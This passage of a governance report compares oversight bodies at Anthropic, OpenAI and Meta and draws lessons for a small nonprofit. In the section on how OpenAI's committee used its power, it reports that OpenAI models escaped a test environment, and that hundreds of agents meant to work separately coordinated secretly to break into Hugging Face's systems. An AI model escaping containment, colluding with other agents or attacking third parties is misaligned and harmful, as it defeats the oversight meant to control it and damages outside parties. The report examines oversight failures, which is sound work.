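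The Trust's share in Anthropic has no economic rights, so it earns nothing when the company does well. This helps keep the trustees disinterested, but it also means the share provides no money for staff or outside experts.

The Trust has used its main power. By October 2026 its directors were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell and drug company executive Vas Narasimhan. They have run large organisations, but none of the three is known mainly for work on AI safety. There appears to be no public case of the Trust removing a director or changing a decision about a model, so outsiders cannot tell how it would behave in a serious dispute.

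### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company through a special class of shares and can appoint and remove its directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation also received a stake of about 26%, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Because directors sit on it, it avoids the usual legal problem with giving a decision to outsiders. Its authority comes from a resolution the nonprofit's directors passed in September 2024, and from commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California so that they would not object to the restructuring.

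The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments Delaware obtained, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records a similar agreement with California. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees the safety of the company's model development and releases. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the OpenAI Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

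When deciding "safety and security issues", OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. This goes further than Anthropic's rule, under which directors balance profit against other interests. But OpenAI's rule applies only to these issues, and the company has not published its interpretation of the phrase. Directors could therefore argue that the rule did not apply to the launch of a risky product because it was a commercial matter.

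The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board of directors. However, the chair can attend all board meetings and must receive the information directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety. The chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

Within a year, the Foundation also had to have a second director who did not serve on the company's board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop a standard method of training chatbots and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within three years and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The choice of someone with these views suggests that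 the company did not want only agreeable overseers.

But Kolter and Christiano are only two of the Foundation's 11 directors. The other nine also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the restructuring. This overlap matters because the Foundation's board gave the committee its authority and might try to reduce that authority after an unwelcome decision.

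The agreement with California makes this difficult. Under its terms, the committee keeps the power to halt releases, the agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. If the directors abolished the power outright, the attorney general would have a strong case. A subtler change would be harder to challenge, because the agreement also covers "material changes" to the committee's authority and requires only advance notice of them.

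The agreement lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the special shares through which the Foundation controls the company. The attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto the change.

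The committee should have plenty of money. The California agreement requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if they disagree. Yet Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and few people in that role could check a new model's safety tests without help.

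The Foundation's wealth also creates a conflict of interest that Anthropic's Trust does not have. Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's stake at nearly $200 billion. If the committee stopped an important release, the stake could lose billions of dollars that the Foundation might otherwise spend on medical research. The mission-only rule forbids directors from considering this loss in safety decisions, but it is hard to check what influenced them.

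### How the committee has used its power

When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He argued that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model. Kolter added that the committee's requests for information had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted. These are among the few known cases of an oversight body at an AI company slowing a release. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delays prevented any harm.

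A more serious test came on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, which reconstructs the events from OpenAI's reports and press coverage, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack.

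OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. On June 27, its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that they did not need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired the fault and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

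Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about any of the earlier problems. Its remit covers developing models as well as releasing them, so it could have demanded stronger safeguards. But the power to stop a release does not help prevent an accident during testing unless someone tells the committee about the warning signs. The committee has a right to receive the same papers as the company's directors, but this does not help if the directors have not heard about the problem either.

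OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee its investigation of the attack. California's attorney general also opened an investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. In early September, OpenAI released Astra, a model it had classified as having critical cybersecurity capabilities. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say on such releases and that Kolter had made no public comment on the recent incidents. The committee gave the public no way to judge whether it had examined Astra thoroughly and had good reasons to allow its release.

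### Proposals for independent oversight of AI companies

Members of Meta's Oversight Board spent much of 2026 arguing that AI companies need a similar body. In July, the board warned that leading AI models might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*). Bell describes the warning as an attempt to extend the board's influence beyond Meta.

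Yoshino and Lemos published the most detailed proposal that month, in response to a blog post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI needs both legislation and stronger self-governance by the industry. They agree that laws are necessary but slow, and propose that AI companies submit specific decisions to independent bodies that publish their reasoning.

Yoshino and Lemos want oversight bodies to judge companies by standards that the companies cannot change for their own convenience. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law. Anthropic has published a "constitution", a set of principles for its Claude models, but Yoshino and Lemos cite a colleague's objection that it has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights. A user who thought Claude had broken the constitution could complain to Anthropic, but not to an independent body with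 the power to decide the case.

Yoshino and Lemos also list minimum requirements for an oversight body. None of the three existing bodies clearly meets all of them.

| Requirement | Oversight Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money the company cannot take back | Yes, through 2028 | The Trust's share brings it no income | The Foundation has its own assets, and the company must supply resources |
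| Secure terms | Three years, with removal only for misconduct | One year, with trustees choosing successors | Members serve as directors of the Foundation |
| Binding decisions | On individual posts | On who fills most directors' seats | On safety measures and releases |
| Published reasons | Yes | No | No |
| Public response from the company | Yes | No | No |

The requirement to publish reasons is especially important. Outsiders know far more about the Oversight Board's rulings on single photographs than about the committee's decisions on some of the world's most powerful AI models. Some of the committee's reasons would have to stay secret because they could reveal how to misuse a model, but it could still publish how many releases it reviewed, delayed and approved.

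Another board member, Nossel (2026), drew on the same experience in September in *Tying Tech to the Mast* to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title alludes to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens, just as a company that wants to bind itself must do so before it is tempted.

On October 1, the Oversight Board appealed directly to AI developers in an open letter, arguing in the title that AI needs independent oversight but that "we have to design it right" (*Open Letter*, 2026). According to Sina Finance (2026), the board insists in the letter that an oversight body must be independent of the company it oversees, have diverse members, and not work in isolation.

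These proposals deserve some caution because their supporters belong to a body that depends on one company and would benefit from new clients. Their experience is also mostly with decisions a company can reverse. If Meta wrongly deletes a photograph, the board can order the company to restore it months later, and the harm is usually limited. But no ruling can recall an AI model after a company has released its weights for anyone to download.

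The Oversight Board's method would fit some AI disputes much better than others. It could suit a case where an AI company has closed a user's account, or where a chatbot refuses to answer a journalist's questions about a war. To deal with a dangerous model, a body needs the power to act before release, as at OpenAI, and enough technical staff to use that power. If the body also published its reasons, as Yoshino and Lemos want, that could help outsiders check whether it had used its power well.

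### What a small nonprofit could copy

The hypothetical nonprofit has no shares, and a government is unlikely to negotiate a detailed agreement with an organisation of 12 people. The nonprofit could still copy several features of these company oversight bodies, although no real nonprofit that collects data about AI appears to have given those features to an ethics oversight board.

The chair's access at OpenAI is the easiest arrangement to copy. The chair of the invented nonprofit's ethics oversight board could attend every governing board meeting without a vote and receive the same papers as the directors. This would cost a few hours' pay each year and make it harder for the chief executive to keep a new contract with the AI company secret from the ethics board. The chair also needs information from staff because, as the Hugging Face attack shows, the directors may not know about a problem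 themselves.

The nonprofit could also adapt OpenAI's mission-only rule. It has no shareholders, but one funder pays 40% of its budget, so its bylaws could forbid directors to consider the effect on any grant when they decide whether to publish a dangerous test result. A director could still break this rule secretly, but could no longer argue in a meeting for withholding a result to protect funding.

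Meta's combination of binding rulings and compulsory responses would also suit the nonprofit, provided the charter closed the gap that Meta used in January 2025. A veto over transfers of donated conversations has little effect if the chief executive can rewrite the access policy, so policy changes should also need the ethics oversight board's consent.

The nonprofit could save $226,000 over several years, about 7.5% of one year's budget, to cover the board's full estimated cost for two years. A community foundation or university could hold the money in an irrevocable fund. Setting aside only the members' fees would leave the board without money for its secretary. The nonprofit could also publish a list of the board's recommendations and the outcome of each at almost no cost.

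The Trust's power to elect directors depends on a special share, but some states let a nonprofit give outsiders a similar right in its bylaws. If an outside body chose three of the nonprofit's five directors, the bylaws should require it to fill any vacancy within a month and should not give any manager a tie-breaking vote. Otherwise, with one of the three seats empty, the remaining directors could split two against two, and a tie-breaking vote for the chief executive would return control to management.

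Other features depend on size. The Oversight Board has decided enough cases to build a body of precedent, but a board that heard six cases a year would need more than 33 years to decide 200. OpenAI accepted the attorneys general's conditions so that they would not object to a restructuring worth many billions of dollars. A nonprofit that only wants to reassure its donors gives officials no similar opportunity to demand concessions.

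Public attention also helps enforce the boards' decisions at these companies. If Meta defied a ruling by the Oversight Board, newspapers around the world would report it within hours, whereas perhaps nobody outside the invented nonprofit would notice if it quietly ignored its board. A small organisation therefore needs a rule that someone can enforce in court more than Meta does.
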